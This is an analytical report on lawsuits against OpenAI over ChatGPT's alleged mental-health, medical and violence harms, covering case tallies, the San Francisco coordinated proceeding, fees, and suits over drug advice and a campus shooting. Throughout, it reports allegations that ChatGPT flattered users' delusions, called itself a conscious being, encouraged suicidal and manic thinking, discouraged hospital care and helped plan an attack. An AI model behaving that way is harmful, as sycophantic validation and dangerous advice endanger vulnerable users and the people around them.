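John Jacquez, a 34-year-old from the San Francisco Bay Area, had schizoaffective disorder, which combines psychosis with episodes of depression or mania, long before he used a chatbot. He had been in hospital three times by 2019, then had about five stable years. According to Dupré's *Man Who Had Managed Mental Illness Effectively for Years*, he asked ChatGPT in 2024 about a "mathematical cosmology" he thought he had discovered. His family doubted it, but ChatGPT praised it, and in September he went back into hospital. Dupré doesn't name Jacquez's lawyers.

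He was psychotic again by April 2025, when OpenAI expanded ChatGPT's memory. Within a day, according to transcripts in his complaint, ChatGPT was claiming to be a conscious spiritual being that his cosmology had awakened. He stopped sleeping, injured himself and spent about four weeks in hospital and intensive outpatient care. On 17 May he told ChatGPT that he had seen a religious apparition while sleep-deprived in hospital. It replied that the vision was a revelation and not a hallucination.

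Jacquez can hardly claim that ChatGPT caused his disorder, but he has good evidence that it made the illness worse. The May exchange is particularly damaging to OpenAI because he had just told ChatGPT two things that suggested a hallucination. He also says that he recognised his earlier delusions and sought treatment for them, but that ChatGPT's approval stopped him from noticing this time. OpenAI will probably answer that schizoaffective disorder often returns without chatbot use. Joe Simpson, a forensic psychiatrist, expects companies to argue first that excessive chatbot use was a symptom of an independent illness (Frances, Pierre and Simpson, 2026, *The Psychiatrist’s Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI*).

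The dates may make this case useful to the other plaintiffs, many of whom need to show that GPT-4o was dangerous even without the faulty update of April 2025. Jacquez's first relapse came seven months before that update. If GPT-4o contributed to that relapse, the model was already dangerous before the update, at least for someone with his history. He also says he began to doubt his delusions in August 2025, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o and responded less warmly. Similarly, doctors who suspect a drug of causing a side effect check whether it fades when the patient stops taking the drug. But Jacquez was also reading news reports about people with similar delusions, so the new model may not be the only reason he began to doubt his own.

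### Why the tallies differ

The figure of eleven probably comes from The Recorder. Frances and colleagues cite its 26 January article, with a headline about new California suits that "bring to 11" the claims linking ChatGPT to mental health harm. On the same day, the San Francisco court received notice of Gray's and DeCruise's suits. Those two, the eight cases in the petition and First County Bank's suit make eleven. The court received notice of Jacquez's suit three days later.

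On this reading, the press count left out Jacquez and Lyons, and other reporters repeated it in February without updating it. The arithmetic fits well, but it doesn't establish which cases The Recorder counted, because someone who knew about Lyons but had missed another case would also have reached eleven.

Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reported thirteen cases on 2 February, after the hearing but before Murphy signed his order. The thirteenth was probably Taylor Rose Knowlton v. OpenAI. The petitioners' lawyers had included it in an updated list they emailed to the court before the hearing. The San Francisco Superior Court explains in a footnote to the order that it had received no other information showing proper notice of the case, so Murphy left Knowlton out and allowed the parties to raise the matter with the judge who would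 take over. The footnote doesn't give the court, filing date or alleged harm, so the case is not in the table. If it is a mental health claim from the same period, the total is at least fourteen.

The number then appeared to fall from the twelve Murphy had listed to ten. On 12 March, Mealey's *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the Judicial Council, which administers California's courts, had agreed to coordinate "an initial batch of 10 actions". Removing Edelson PC's two cases, whose plaintiffs had opposed coordination, would leave ten, but Murphy had included both, so the match may be a coincidence.

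Some tallies count different kinds of cases. In its article on Gray's suit, Futurism counted "at least eight" cases over deaths. The table also has eight by then if Lyons is included. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* gives the same total as Murphy but describes all twelve cases as wrongful death suits. Only seven are, because the other five plaintiffs, Madden, Brooks, Irwin, DeCruise and Jacquez, are alive and suing over their own injuries. The difference matters to anyone estimating what OpenAI might have to pay or using the number as a count of deaths.

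The psychiatrist Joseph Pierre told Frances that there were at least ten suits against OpenAI and Character.AI by the end of 2025. That figure is too cautious, since the table lists ten against OpenAI alone by that date, and the petitioners counted another six pending against Character.AI in November. Later in the interview, Pierre referred to thousands of suits over chatbots, but he seems to have been thinking of those against social media companies.

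Courthouse News calls Gordon "Austin Gray", so anyone compiling a list of victims from news stories could count him twice. Even the lawyers who filed most of the cases give inconsistent counts. In the petition, they describe filing Shamblin's suit and then "five more", which makes six, but they list seven on the opening pages.

### Harm that never reaches a court file

The total went from one to eight in a day because SMVLC and TJLP decided to file together. The injuries had happened over several months, so the filing dates show when the lawyers were ready and are a poor guide to when ChatGPT was most dangerous.

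Lawyers also have many unfiled claims. In the November petition, SMVLC and TJLP wrote that they were investigating "dozens of other potential claimants" against OpenAI. They will presumably reject some, and others may be strong cases that can wait. Under California's two-year limit, a lawyer whose client fell ill in the summer of 2025 could delay filing until a judge had ruled on OpenAI's first legal objections.

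A company can also settle with a family before the family sues, and require confidentiality. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has done this, but a confidential settlement would be unlikely to leave any.

The arbitration that OpenAI's terms require is nearly as hard for outsiders to see. California makes arbitration providers publish basic data about consumer cases, such as the company's name and the result. A reader might learn from this data that somebody had brought a claim against OpenAI, but not that the claim concerned a psychotic episode.

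The number of suits also can't show how often the harm occurs. OpenAI could divide its roughly 800 million weekly users by thirteen suits to get about one suit per 60 million users, which would make the danger look tiny by assuming that everyone who was harmed sued. If the plaintiffs instead applied the claim rate of under 2% from the New York study of medical negligence, thirteen valid suits would imply at least 650 injured people. But nobody knows whether chatbot users sue at a similar rate, and no court has found any of the thirteen claims valid.

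The count has kept rising. In June 2026, KSL's *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* put the number of similar suits at 18. The coordinated proceeding alone had 19 when the court appointed Rachel Lanier as co-lead counsel, according to the Lanier Law Firm. By then many firms were advertising for clients, so the number would probably have risen even if ChatGPT had caused no new harm.

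## The coordinated proceeding in San Francisco

On 14 November 2025, eight days after SMVLC and TJLP filed their seven suits, the two organisations and the Lanier firm petitioned California's Judicial Council to put those suits and the Raines' before a single judge. OpenAI supported the request, but the Raines, who had sued first, opposed it. A judge granted the petition in February 2026, and by December the proceeding, officially *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, JCCP 5431, included 33 cases.

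### The petition

In the petition that the San Francisco Superior Court later granted, the lawyers call litigation over chatbot harm "a newly emerging mass tort with a paucity of appellate authority". The lack of appeal decisions helped their argument, because judges working separately are more likely to contradict each other when no higher court has settled the law. Calling the suits a mass tort also helped, because California's court rules provisionally treat mass torts as complex cases, which qualify for closer management by a judge.

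Eight suits are very few for a mass tort, so the lawyers also mentioned dozens of other possible claimants they were investigating. They were right to expect more suits, though coordination itself makes new suits cheaper to bring.

The appeal decisions they relied on concerned much larger groups. In McGhan, the 1992 breast implant decision, the appeal court overruled a trial judge who had refused to coordinate about 600 suits. It thought the lawyers could prepare the cases more efficiently together, and that the coordinating judge could separate any case that proved unusual. In Ford Motor Warranty Cases (2017), the appeal court also overruled a judge who had refused to add 460 suits over allegedly defective cars to an existing group because each car had its own repair history.

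Ford probably helped the petitioners more than McGhan did, because a car's repair history is a reasonable analogy for a plaintiff's psychiatric history. The appeal court in Ford accepted that each car would need individual attention but still saw a benefit in combining early discovery and motions. However, a psychiatric history could decide a whole ChatGPT case. That is a good reason to hold separate trials, which coordination allows, but a weaker reason to question the same OpenAI engineer eight times.

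The lawyers also cited Isaak v. Superior Court (2022), which arose from suits over the herbicide paraquat, as an example of coordination involving four manufacturers. They didn't mention that the appeal court had held that the judge in a coordinated proceeding could refuse William Isaak's request for an early trial. California normally gives a plaintiff over 70 an early trial if poor health makes it necessary. The decision is worrying for any family that wants to reach a jury quickly.

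The practical argument for coordination was strong. If lawyers in all eight cases separately questioned the same 20 company witnesses, they would take 160 depositions instead of 20. But the petitioners' minimum of 25 lay witnesses looks low, since it allows only about three per case. Irwin's case alone could require testimony from his mother, his former partner and people he worked with. Underestimating the number of these individual witnesses makes the cases look more alike than they are.

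The petitioners also argued that mass torts almost always settle only after a court has brought the cases together. Less than two months later, SMVLC and TJLP reached a settlement in principle with Character.AI and Google in cases from four states that no court had brought together. But those cases were few, and the same two organisations had been running them. OpenAI faced several competing firms, which gave it more reason to want one group of lawyers to negotiate with.

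*The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, calls the petition "a partisan presentation". The lawyers wrote in the petition that discovery had not begun in any of the eight cases. That was doubtful even then, because OpenAI had asked the Raines in October for footage of Adam's memorial services.

### Why a family might stay out

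The Raines and First County Bank filed a joint opposition. Edelson PC represented both, which explains why Daily Journal reported objections from only one plaintiffs' lawyer. The judge's order does not describe their arguments, but the state of their cases suggests several reasons to object.

The Raines' case was further along than the others. They had amended their complaint in October, and OpenAI answered it on 25 November, Bloomberg Law reported. The petitioners had argued that coordination was well timed because no defendant had answered in any case. OpenAI's answer made that untrue within 11 days, two months before the hearing. If the Raines' case was coordinated with the others, they might have to wait while OpenAI challenged complaints that other lawyers had written.

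The Raines could also lose their chance of having the first trial over a death linked to ChatGPT, which they might well have had outside the group. In a coordinated proceeding, lawyers for both sides usually propose bellwether cases, and the judge chooses among them or sets the method for choosing. OpenAI would have good reason to prefer a case brought by an adult with a more complicated history to one over the death of a 16-year-old whose father had already testified before the Senate.

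Other firms' lawyers would also argue the shared legal questions. If they argued badly that ChatGPT was a product, the Raines could lose their strict liability claims too. Outside the coordinated proceeding, Edelson PC could have made its own argument, though the judge might still have followed the coordinated ruling.

The bank had another reason, which was that Suzanne Adams was not the one using ChatGPT. For example, a ruling on whether a user should have heeded a warning would do little to help decide whether OpenAI owed a duty to the user's mother. The petitioners could cite McGhan to answer that the coordinating judge can treat an unusual case separately.

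Joining a group could also help the Raines by letting them share the cost of discovery and use evidence that OpenAI had received similar complaints from other users. These benefits matter most to a client whose lawyer can't afford a long case alone, and Edelson PC probably can.

The firm also had its own interests at stake, since it might not get to lead the group and might have to give part of its fee to the firms that did. A client deciding whether to oppose coordination should ask how much the fee is influencing the lawyer's advice.

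TJLP was in an awkward position because it had helped the Raines sue in August and was now asking a court to put their case in a group they didn't want to join.

OpenAI's support is easier to explain, because it could make its main legal arguments once and its employees wouldn't have to give the same testimony in several cases. The company had also filed a motion to pause proceedings, due to be heard on 19 February, which the coordination order made unnecessary. When Judge Seeborg later let the federal suit by Soelberg's estate go ahead, he also rejected OpenAI's claim that the family's two suits were improper forum shopping (seeking the most favorable court), according to The Answer San Diego.

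A coordinated proceeding attracts more claims, which was a disadvantage for OpenAI. The company apparently still preferred facing more cases in one court to facing a few in several, particularly when one of those few was moving quickly.

### The order of 3 February 2026

In California, a coordination motion judge decides only whether the cases belong together, and a coordination trial judge then runs them. Kerschner, Ross and Gibbons (2026) report in *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* that the Judicial Council assigned the motion judge in December. Judge Stephen Murphy held the hearing on 30 January and signed the order four days later.

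Murphy found that the cases were complex and suitable for coordination, but he gave no detailed reasons and did not discuss the opponents' arguments. He included twelve cases from four counties and recommended San Francisco, where OpenAI is based, as the site. He also sent all appeals to a single court, the First Appellate District.

The petitioners titled their papers "ChatGPT Psychological Harm Litigation", but the proceeding's official title uses "Product Liability" instead. OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT is a product, and the title has no bearing on that dispute.

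Under Murphy's pause, nobody could challenge a complaint or ask the court to compel discovery until the trial judge took over. The only exception was that where discovery had already begun, the two sides still had to negotiate in good faith over incomplete answers. The Raines could therefore keep asking OpenAI for material it owed them, but couldn't ask a judge to make the company hand it over.

The Judicial Council agreed to coordination in March, Mealey's reported. First County Bank's case was still part of the coordinated proceedings in April, according to Daily Journal.

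Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* welcomed coordination as a more efficient way to pursue "systemic claims" about OpenAI's chatbots. Murphy decided nothing about what OpenAI knew, and the plaintiffs still have to prove that the danger was foreseeable. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) nevertheless suggests that, with the cases together, OpenAI can no longer win by arguing that it couldn't have known of the danger.

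### Judge Schulman and the plaintiffs' leaders

The coordination trial judge is Ethan Schulman of the San Francisco Superior Court, who had handled large disputes involving technology companies before. In August 2020 he ordered Uber and Lyft to stop classifying their California drivers as independent contractors, but an appeals court paused the order and voters then exempted the companies.

According to Swift, Schulman began planning the litigation at a hearing on 24 July 2026, almost eleven months after the Raines sued. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that by 4 August he had approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs. The team has eleven posts, and its members would typically divide the work like this.

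| Post | Number | Usual work |
|---|---|---|
| Co-lead counsel | 4 | Decide strategy, argue the main motions, direct discovery, choose general experts, negotiate with the defendants |
| Liaison counsel | 1 | Pass orders and documents between the court and the other firms, and keep contact lists |
| Steering committee | 6 | Review documents, take depositions, prepare experts and often help pay for the shared work |

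Rachel Lanier is one of the co-leads, according to the Lanier Law Firm. MLex's summary doesn't name any of them, and the firm's announcement names only Lanier. Her firm had joined only one of the seven November suits, the one for Zane Shamblin's parents, but it had signed the petition. It also had recent trial experience from K.G.M. v. Meta, which would be useful to SMVLC and TJLP.

Lawyers without a leadership post still represent their own clients. They collect medical records, prepare the family's testimony and pass on settlement offers, which each client can refuse. But they usually can't question an OpenAI executive about an issue the cases share unless the lead lawyers agree, so for that questioning their clients depend on lawyers they didn't hire.

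The plaintiffs' lawyers had proposed the team jointly, so the judge didn't have to choose between rival groups. But a joint proposal can also hide a deal between firms to support each other's candidates. The *Manual for Complex Litigation*, a federal guide for judges, therefore advises courts to examine such proposals before accepting them.

Schulman warned the lawyers against duplicating work and running up costs. He told them to collaborate "without undue disagreement or delay" and said he would restructure the team if they didn't. He had reason to worry about duplication, because there were about two dozen suits at the time and the plaintiffs had roughly one leadership post for every two. That many leaders would make more sense if the number of cases doubled, as the plaintiffs' lawyers had told him it might.

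Judges can change these teams, as Judge Gonzalez Rogers did in the federal social media litigation in early 2024, after private meetings with some of the plaintiffs' lawyers. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *MDL Case Mgmt Order No. 9 Adjustments to Plaintiffs Leadership*, she moved Chris Seeger from co-lead counsel to a role advising the co-leads and handling settlement. She also made Joseph VanZandt, who later argued for Kaley before her trial, a liaison between the federal and state proceedings, because he was already helping to lead the state proceeding in Los Angeles.

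### How the leaders get paid

Leaders earn the usual contingency fees from their own clients and can also receive a common-benefit fee for work that helps all the plaintiffs. Judges allow this because firms would otherwise have little reason to pay for a deposition that competitors could use for free.

The judge usually orders defendants to hold back a percentage of every settlement or award in the group. One part pays the lawyers for their shared work, and another repays shared expenses. The lawyers record their hours, and the judge later approves a division of the money, often on the recommendation of a committee of lawyers. If the plaintiffs recover nothing, the firms lose their time and the money they advanced.

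The common-benefit fee normally comes out of the client's own lawyer's fee, so the client doesn't pay twice. Suppose a client settles for $1 million and the judge has set aside 6% for common-benefit fees and 2% for shared costs. The $20,000 in shared costs comes off first. If the client's lawyer charges a third of the rest, the fee is about $327,000, of which $60,000 goes to the common-benefit lawyers. The client's lawyer keeps about $267,000, and the client gets about $653,000, less any costs particular to the case.

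These funds can be very large. In the federal litigation over the painkiller Vioxx, which Merck settled for $4.85 billion, the judge awarded 6.5%, or about $315 million, in common-benefit fees. The ChatGPT proceeding is much smaller. If all 33 cases recovered $6 million each, the amount of Kaley's verdict, a 6% fee would raise about $12 million for as many as eleven firms. The firms might work for several years before receiving any of it.

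The leaders therefore benefit when more people sue, including clients of other firms. They also have a reason to prefer one large settlement to a series of trials, because a settlement fills the fund at once. They still have a reason to hold out for more money, since their share is a percentage of the total. A family that mainly wants a public trial may have different priorities from the lawyers running its case.

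The fees could also cause conflict with Edelson PC, which had already investigated the Raine case and could end up paying for general work it would rather have done itself. Leaders can ask firms outside a proceeding for a share if those firms use the leaders' documents or experts, usually under a written agreement. Otherwise, a state judge has little power over fees in a federal case.

The suits that Edelson (2026) brought in April over a mass shooting are in federal court, so they can't be added to the San Francisco proceeding. The firm may have had other reasons to choose federal court, including that the victims' families live in Canada.

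### The position in December 2026

Lanier's firm counted 19 cases when the court appointed her. By 1 December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A party has to ask for a new suit to be added, other parties can object, and Schulman decides.

TJLP, now called Tech Justice Law, and its co-counsel filed four of the later suits on 14 October. It had already filed a dozen against OpenAI in California's state courts, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). If all of these suits have joined the proceeding, the organisation is involved in about half of the cases.

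Tech Justice Law's partners have changed too. It filed one of the October suits with SMVLC but two others, for Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, with McKool Smith, a trial firm best known for patent and commercial disputes (Tech Justice Law, 2026). Both plaintiffs say that months of manipulation by ChatGPT made them psychotic. McKool Smith has many other kinds of well-paid work to choose from, so its involvement suggests that lawyers outside personal injury practice now think these cases are worth the risk.

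The suit with SMVLC concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. His father, Charbel, alleges that ChatGPT turned his son's interest in Stoic philosophy into a belief that life was suffering and death was freedom. He says Mathias had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause.

The date of his death makes the case important for the whole group. The petitioners had told Murphy that all their cases involved the same version of ChatGPT, built on GPT-4o. But OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and according to the complaint, Mathias began to express suicidal thoughts in late March. The replies he received after that must have come from a later model.

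This could cause trouble for the lawyers leading the group. To show that a safer design was feasible, they may want to point to GPT-5, which Jacquez says responded less warmly to his delusions. Habib's lawyers will have to argue that one of its successors was still dangerous. Both arguments can be right, since a model can be safer than the one before it and still not safe enough for a 15-year-old. But OpenAI can use any praise from one group of plaintiffs for the newer models against the other group. Schulman could separate the cases by model, but that would lose some of the efficiency that justified coordinating them.

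First County Bank's suit also names Microsoft as a defendant, which the seven November suits didn't. The bank alleges that Microsoft approved the release of GPT-4o despite knowing that OpenAI had cut its safety testing short. As with Google in Megan Garcia's case, the plaintiffs will need evidence of what Microsoft knew and did, because investing in OpenAI wouldn't by itself make Microsoft liable for OpenAI's products.

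In December the court had yet to decide the main legal question, which is whether ChatGPT is a service, as OpenAI argues. National Law Review predicts that the outcome of the proceeding will depend on the answer, but this is true only of the strict liability claims. If Schulman dismisses those and keeps the negligence claims, the plaintiffs will be in the same position as Kaley, who won her case on negligence claims.

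If the claims survive, the plaintiffs' lawyers will seek OpenAI's internal safety evaluations, red-teaming results and messages about product plans. OpenAI will probably want the plaintiffs' full chat histories and medical records in return. The two sides will also have to agree on how to protect private conversations, including those of users who never sued. Plaintiffs may request those users' conversations to look for similar failures, but the users may not want strangers to read what they confided in ChatGPT.

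Other courts may rule on some of the same facts first. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the day Tech Justice Law filed its four suits, and Florida had sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix explain that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making false claims about safety, so they can probably avoid much of the argument over what made each user ill. Schulman has no control over these cases, but documents made public in them could help the San Francisco plaintiffs.

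In July Swift reported that the litigation could last for years. In the Los Angeles social media cases, about 27 months passed between Judge Kuhl's ruling on the complaints and the start of jury selection for Kaley's trial. At the same pace, a ruling from Schulman in January 2027 would lead to a first trial in April 2029. Schulman has far fewer cases and essentially one product to deal with, so he might reach trial sooner. But the Raines could easily wait more than three years after suing, and he might not choose their case for the first trial.

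## Suits over violence, medical advice and disability

San Francisco has fewer than half of the injury and state suits against OpenAI. The coordinated proceeding there had 33 on 1 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal. *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026), a post on the AI litigation blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, gives an unofficial count of about 80 nationwide in mid-October.

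The newer plaintiffs include nine states, people who say they followed ChatGPT's medical advice, and victims of a shooting who blame ChatGPT for helping the gunman. Their lawyers are also more varied. The table lists the private cases discussed here.

| Plaintiff | Filed in 2026 | Lawyers | Alleged harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rita Chesterton | 5 March | Platkin LLP | Delusions, psychotic break |
| Paul Hebert | 6 May | None | Dependency, a crisis at home |
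| Leila Turner-Scott | May | SMVLC, Tech Justice Law | Son's fatal overdose |
| Scott Winters | 22 July | Tech Justice Law, SMVLC, a Temple University institute | Late diagnosis of blood clots |
| A man with bipolar disorder | July | Not identified | Mania, suicide attempt |
| Reese Gourley | August | Not identified | Injury in a mass shooting |
| Widow of a shooting victim | By October | Not identified | Husband's death in the same shooting |
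| Mariah Hill, Garrett Works | 14 October | Tech Justice Law, McKool Smith | Psychosis |
| Charbel Habib | 14 October | Tech Justice Law, SMVLC | Son's suicide |
| James Gates | 14 October | Tech Justice Law and co-counsel | Not identified |
| Parents of Bowen Wan | 27 October | The Schenk Law Firm | Death after stopping epilepsy medication |

### A former attorney general's firm

Matt Platkin was New Jersey's attorney general from February 2022 to January 2026, and his office investigated or sued Meta, TikTok and Discord. In February 2026 he founded Platkin LLP with lawyers from that office, including Angela Cai, Aaron Haier and Ravi Ramanathan. Within weeks they sued OpenAI, according to *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms* (Redmond, 2026).

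Their client, Rita Chesterton, is a 49-year-old from Pennsylvania who had used ChatGPT for work since 2023. In the summer of 2025 her therapist suggested that she might be autistic, and she began asking ChatGPT about it day and night. She had a psychotic break that July, on a family holiday in Mexico. Her lawyers blame ChatGPT's memory, flattery and human-like manner, as the November plaintiffs did.

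Chesterton says she repeatedly asked ChatGPT to stop ending its replies with questions and suggestions, but it kept doing so. An ordinary consumer would expect a product to obey that instruction, and OpenAI could have added a setting to turn them off without changing what ChatGPT says about any subject.

Her lawyers also allege that OpenAI dropped an instruction to reject users' false premises, so that ChatGPT would not try to persuade someone who thought the Earth was flat. The first Model Spec, from May 2024, has a similar example, but in it OpenAI wanted the model to state the scientific consensus before declining to argue, which is quite different from validating a delusion.

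The suit also names Microsoft, as First County Bank's did in December. Redmond describes Microsoft as OpenAI's parent company, but Microsoft owns only 27% of it. The two companies' joint safety board may be more useful to the plaintiffs than Microsoft's stake, because approving a risky release would be Microsoft's own conduct. Chesterton has also sued ten unidentified investors, who would normally be liable only for their own wrongdoing.

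### A plaintiff without a lawyer

Paul Hebert, who founded the AI Recovery Collective and has written a book on dependency, filed his 54-page complaint himself. He had spent months approaching firms with clients in the San Francisco proceeding, but none took his case, according to Tech Observer's *OpenAI Faces Product Liability Lawsuit Over Alleged ChatGPT Harm*. Injury firms turn away most people who ask, so the refusals aren't much evidence against his claim.

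Hebert says that ChatGPT harmed him between March and August 2025. In May, GPT-4o allegedly told him to lock himself down at home while he had a gun. He describes an "iatrogenic" spiral, using the medical term for harm caused by treatment, whereas most plaintiffs in the group describe psychosis.

Hebert's best evidence is about what OpenAI knew. He says he sent the company four written notices about suicide between June and August 2025 and got no reply. That would be a direct warning, while the Raines have to argue that scores from moderation software amounted to one. But Hebert's notices came after the May crisis, so they can only support a claim for harm he suffered after he sent them.

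Hebert is also suing for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Judge Conway dismissed that claim in Megan Garcia's case, partly because the conduct was directed at her son and not at her, but Hebert is suing over conduct directed at himself. He would still have to prove that the conduct was outrageous, and ignoring a user's repeated messages about suicide comes closer to that than flattering a user does.

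Hebert filed his suit as related to the coordinated cases. If it joins them, the lead lawyers will handle the shared discovery for him. Some of those lawyers may belong to firms that turned him down.

### Bipolar disorder as a disability

In July a disabled man with bipolar disorder sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking and behaviour before he tried to kill himself (Carroll, 2026, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*).

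In Darian DeCruise's case, a diagnosis of bipolar disorder mainly helps OpenAI, which can say he would have become ill anyway. Treating the illness as a disability supports a different argument, that a company can reasonably be required to design for the disabled customers it expects. OpenAI has reason to expect such customers, because many people have bipolar disorder and the company has published its own estimate of how many users show signs of mania.

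Turning that into a separate legal claim is harder. California's Unruh Civil Rights Act entitles disabled people to full and equal service from businesses, but a plaintiff generally has to prove either a breach of the federal Americans with Disabilities Act or intentional discrimination. It isn't obvious that a chatbot discriminates against disabled people if it flatters everyone. The man's disability may help him more in an ordinary product liability claim, as evidence that OpenAI could foresee the danger to people like him.

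A remedy could also create problems for disabled users. To protect only people with bipolar disorder, OpenAI would have to guess from users' conversations who has it and then restrict them. Some would call that discrimination or an invasion of privacy. OpenAI could avoid this with a safeguard for everyone, such as an enforced break after many hours of messages.

### Medical advice

Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, says he had symptoms of a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, for six weeks while ChatGPT attributed them to something else. It allegedly discouraged him from going to hospital and used his religious language to gain his trust. He nearly died. Social Media Victims Law Center's *Pastor Sues After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care* names his lawyers as Tiffany Brown of Tech Justice Law and Matthew Bergman, with Laura Bingham of Temple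 University's Institute for Law, Innovation & Technology.

Bowen Wan, a Chinese national, took medication for epilepsy. WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026) describes her as a Seattle woman. According to Law360, her parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication. They say she cut her dose to zero before she died. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) notes that no court has tested whether this contributed to her death.

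These injuries are easier to verify than a psychiatric illness, since a clot shows up on a scan. Causation is still open to argument. Winters has to show that he would have gone to hospital sooner without ChatGPT, and that earlier treatment would have spared him some of the harm. Stopping epilepsy medication is well known to be dangerous, but people with epilepsy sometimes die suddenly even while taking it. OpenAI may also ask whether Wan had already decided to stop taking it.

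The plaintiffs also have to deal with old cases about bad information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who had relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court in California held that the book's contents were not a product. The plaintiffs can answer that the publisher printed the same text for everyone, while ChatGPT responded to one person's symptoms or prescription.

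Lawyers in both cases accuse ChatGPT of practising medicine without a licence, as CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) reported of Winters. The accusation conveys how serious the advice allegedly was, but it also likens ChatGPT to a doctor, who provides a service, and OpenAI says that ChatGPT is a service. Bergman himself compared its conduct to medical malpractice, which is a form of negligence. The plaintiffs could therefore damage their strict liability claims by pressing the comparison too hard.

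Proving that ChatGPT had no licence wouldn't prove that its advice was bad. In Brown v. Shyne (1926), New York's highest court held that a woman allegedly paralysed by an unlicensed chiropractor still had to show that he had treated her without proper skill. California courts don't have to follow that decision, but Winters and Wan's parents will need medical experts in any case.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and should never replace medical care, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces lawsuit alleging ChatGPT provided inaccurate medical advice* (2026). Brown says OpenAI markets the chatbot as a resource for people seeking medical information. A jury may want to know which message Winters was more likely to have noticed.

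The company gave a different answer in May, when Leila Turner-Scott sued over the death of her son Sam, who had allegedly relied on ChatGPT's advice about drugs. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* quotes OpenAI as saying that the version he used is no longer available. That could persuade a judge that an order to change the product is unnecessary, though it doesn't excuse the old version. Wan died in 2026, so OpenAI may find this argument harder to make in her case.

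### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded others at Florida State University in Tallahassee. The widow of one victim and Reese Gourley, a Pennsylvania woman injured in the attack, are each suing OpenAI in federal court. Both allege that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. Gourley has also sued more than a dozen affiliated companies, according to Sutton (2026), in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*.

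OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a woman's suit over the FSU shooting, probably the one the widow filed. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports two of the company's arguments, that it could not have known what the gunman planned and that it had no duty to warn in a way that could have prevented the attack. Law360 also reported that the company raised a free speech defence, which the widow was contesting in October. The judge's decision could be the first important ruling on whether a chatbot company owes anything to the victims of a violent user.

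The first argument has some force, because people ask alarming questions for innocent reasons. A crime novelist, for example, might ask ChatGPT about disposing of a body. KIOA's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman claiming company concealed serious risks* mentions another Florida case, in which prosecutors say a man accused of killing two students had asked it the same thing.

Looking at whole conversations would help, but even very accurate software would flag far more innocent people than attackers. If 80 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users were planning an attack, software that caught all of them and wrongly flagged only one innocent user in 10,000 would also flag about 80,000 innocent people. OpenAI couldn't sensibly report everyone flagged to the police, and its staff would need some way to decide which cases were urgent.

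However, the plaintiffs can argue that ChatGPT should have stopped helping, without claiming that OpenAI should have called the police. Refusing a novelist's question by mistake does little harm, so a company can reasonably refuse on much weaker evidence than it would need to report someone. A gun shop can turn away a worrying customer without being sure what he intends. OpenAI's argument about warnings doesn't rebut this claim.

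The defense can cite Boynton v. Burglass (1991), in which a Florida appeals court refused to adopt California's Tarasoff rule, so even a psychiatrist had no general duty to warn a patient's potential victim. The plaintiffs can cite Conway's ruling that Character.AI's makers owed Sewell Setzer a duty. That ruling is more relevant here than in San Francisco because it interprets Florida law.

### Why violence doesn't fit the social media model

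Kaley's lawyers argued that Instagram and YouTube made her ill by keeping her watching for too long. A gunman, however, can get practical help from a chatbot in a few minutes, and his victims may never have used it. The design features that encourage long use hardly matter in such a case unless ChatGPT also fed his anger or delusions over time, as it allegedly did Stein-Erik Soelberg's. Otherwise, the plaintiffs have to blame the information he received, an argument that lawyers in the social media cases had learned to avoid.

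Victims of violence have also done badly against social media companies. In July 2025 a New York appeals court dismissed suits over a racist mass shooting in Buffalo, holding that Section 230 protected the companies. The plaintiffs had argued that the platforms addicted the gunman to racist material. Kaley won with a similar theory about design eight months later, but she was suing over her own use of social media.

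In Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), the US Supreme Court held that platforms had not aided an Islamic State attack simply by letting the group use the same services as everyone else. OpenAI can argue that it also offered the Florida gunman an ordinary service. The widow can reply that ChatGPT, unlike Twitter, allegedly wrote answers for the attacker who used it.

A jury will also see the gunman as the person mainly responsible. In California, that could greatly reduce what OpenAI owes, as it could in the suit over the killing of Suzanne Adams. Florida law may be more generous to victims. In Merrill Crossings v. McDonald (1997), the state's supreme court refused to let negligent businesses reduce their share of the damages by blaming a man who had deliberately shot a customer. The legislature changed that rule for property owners in 2023.

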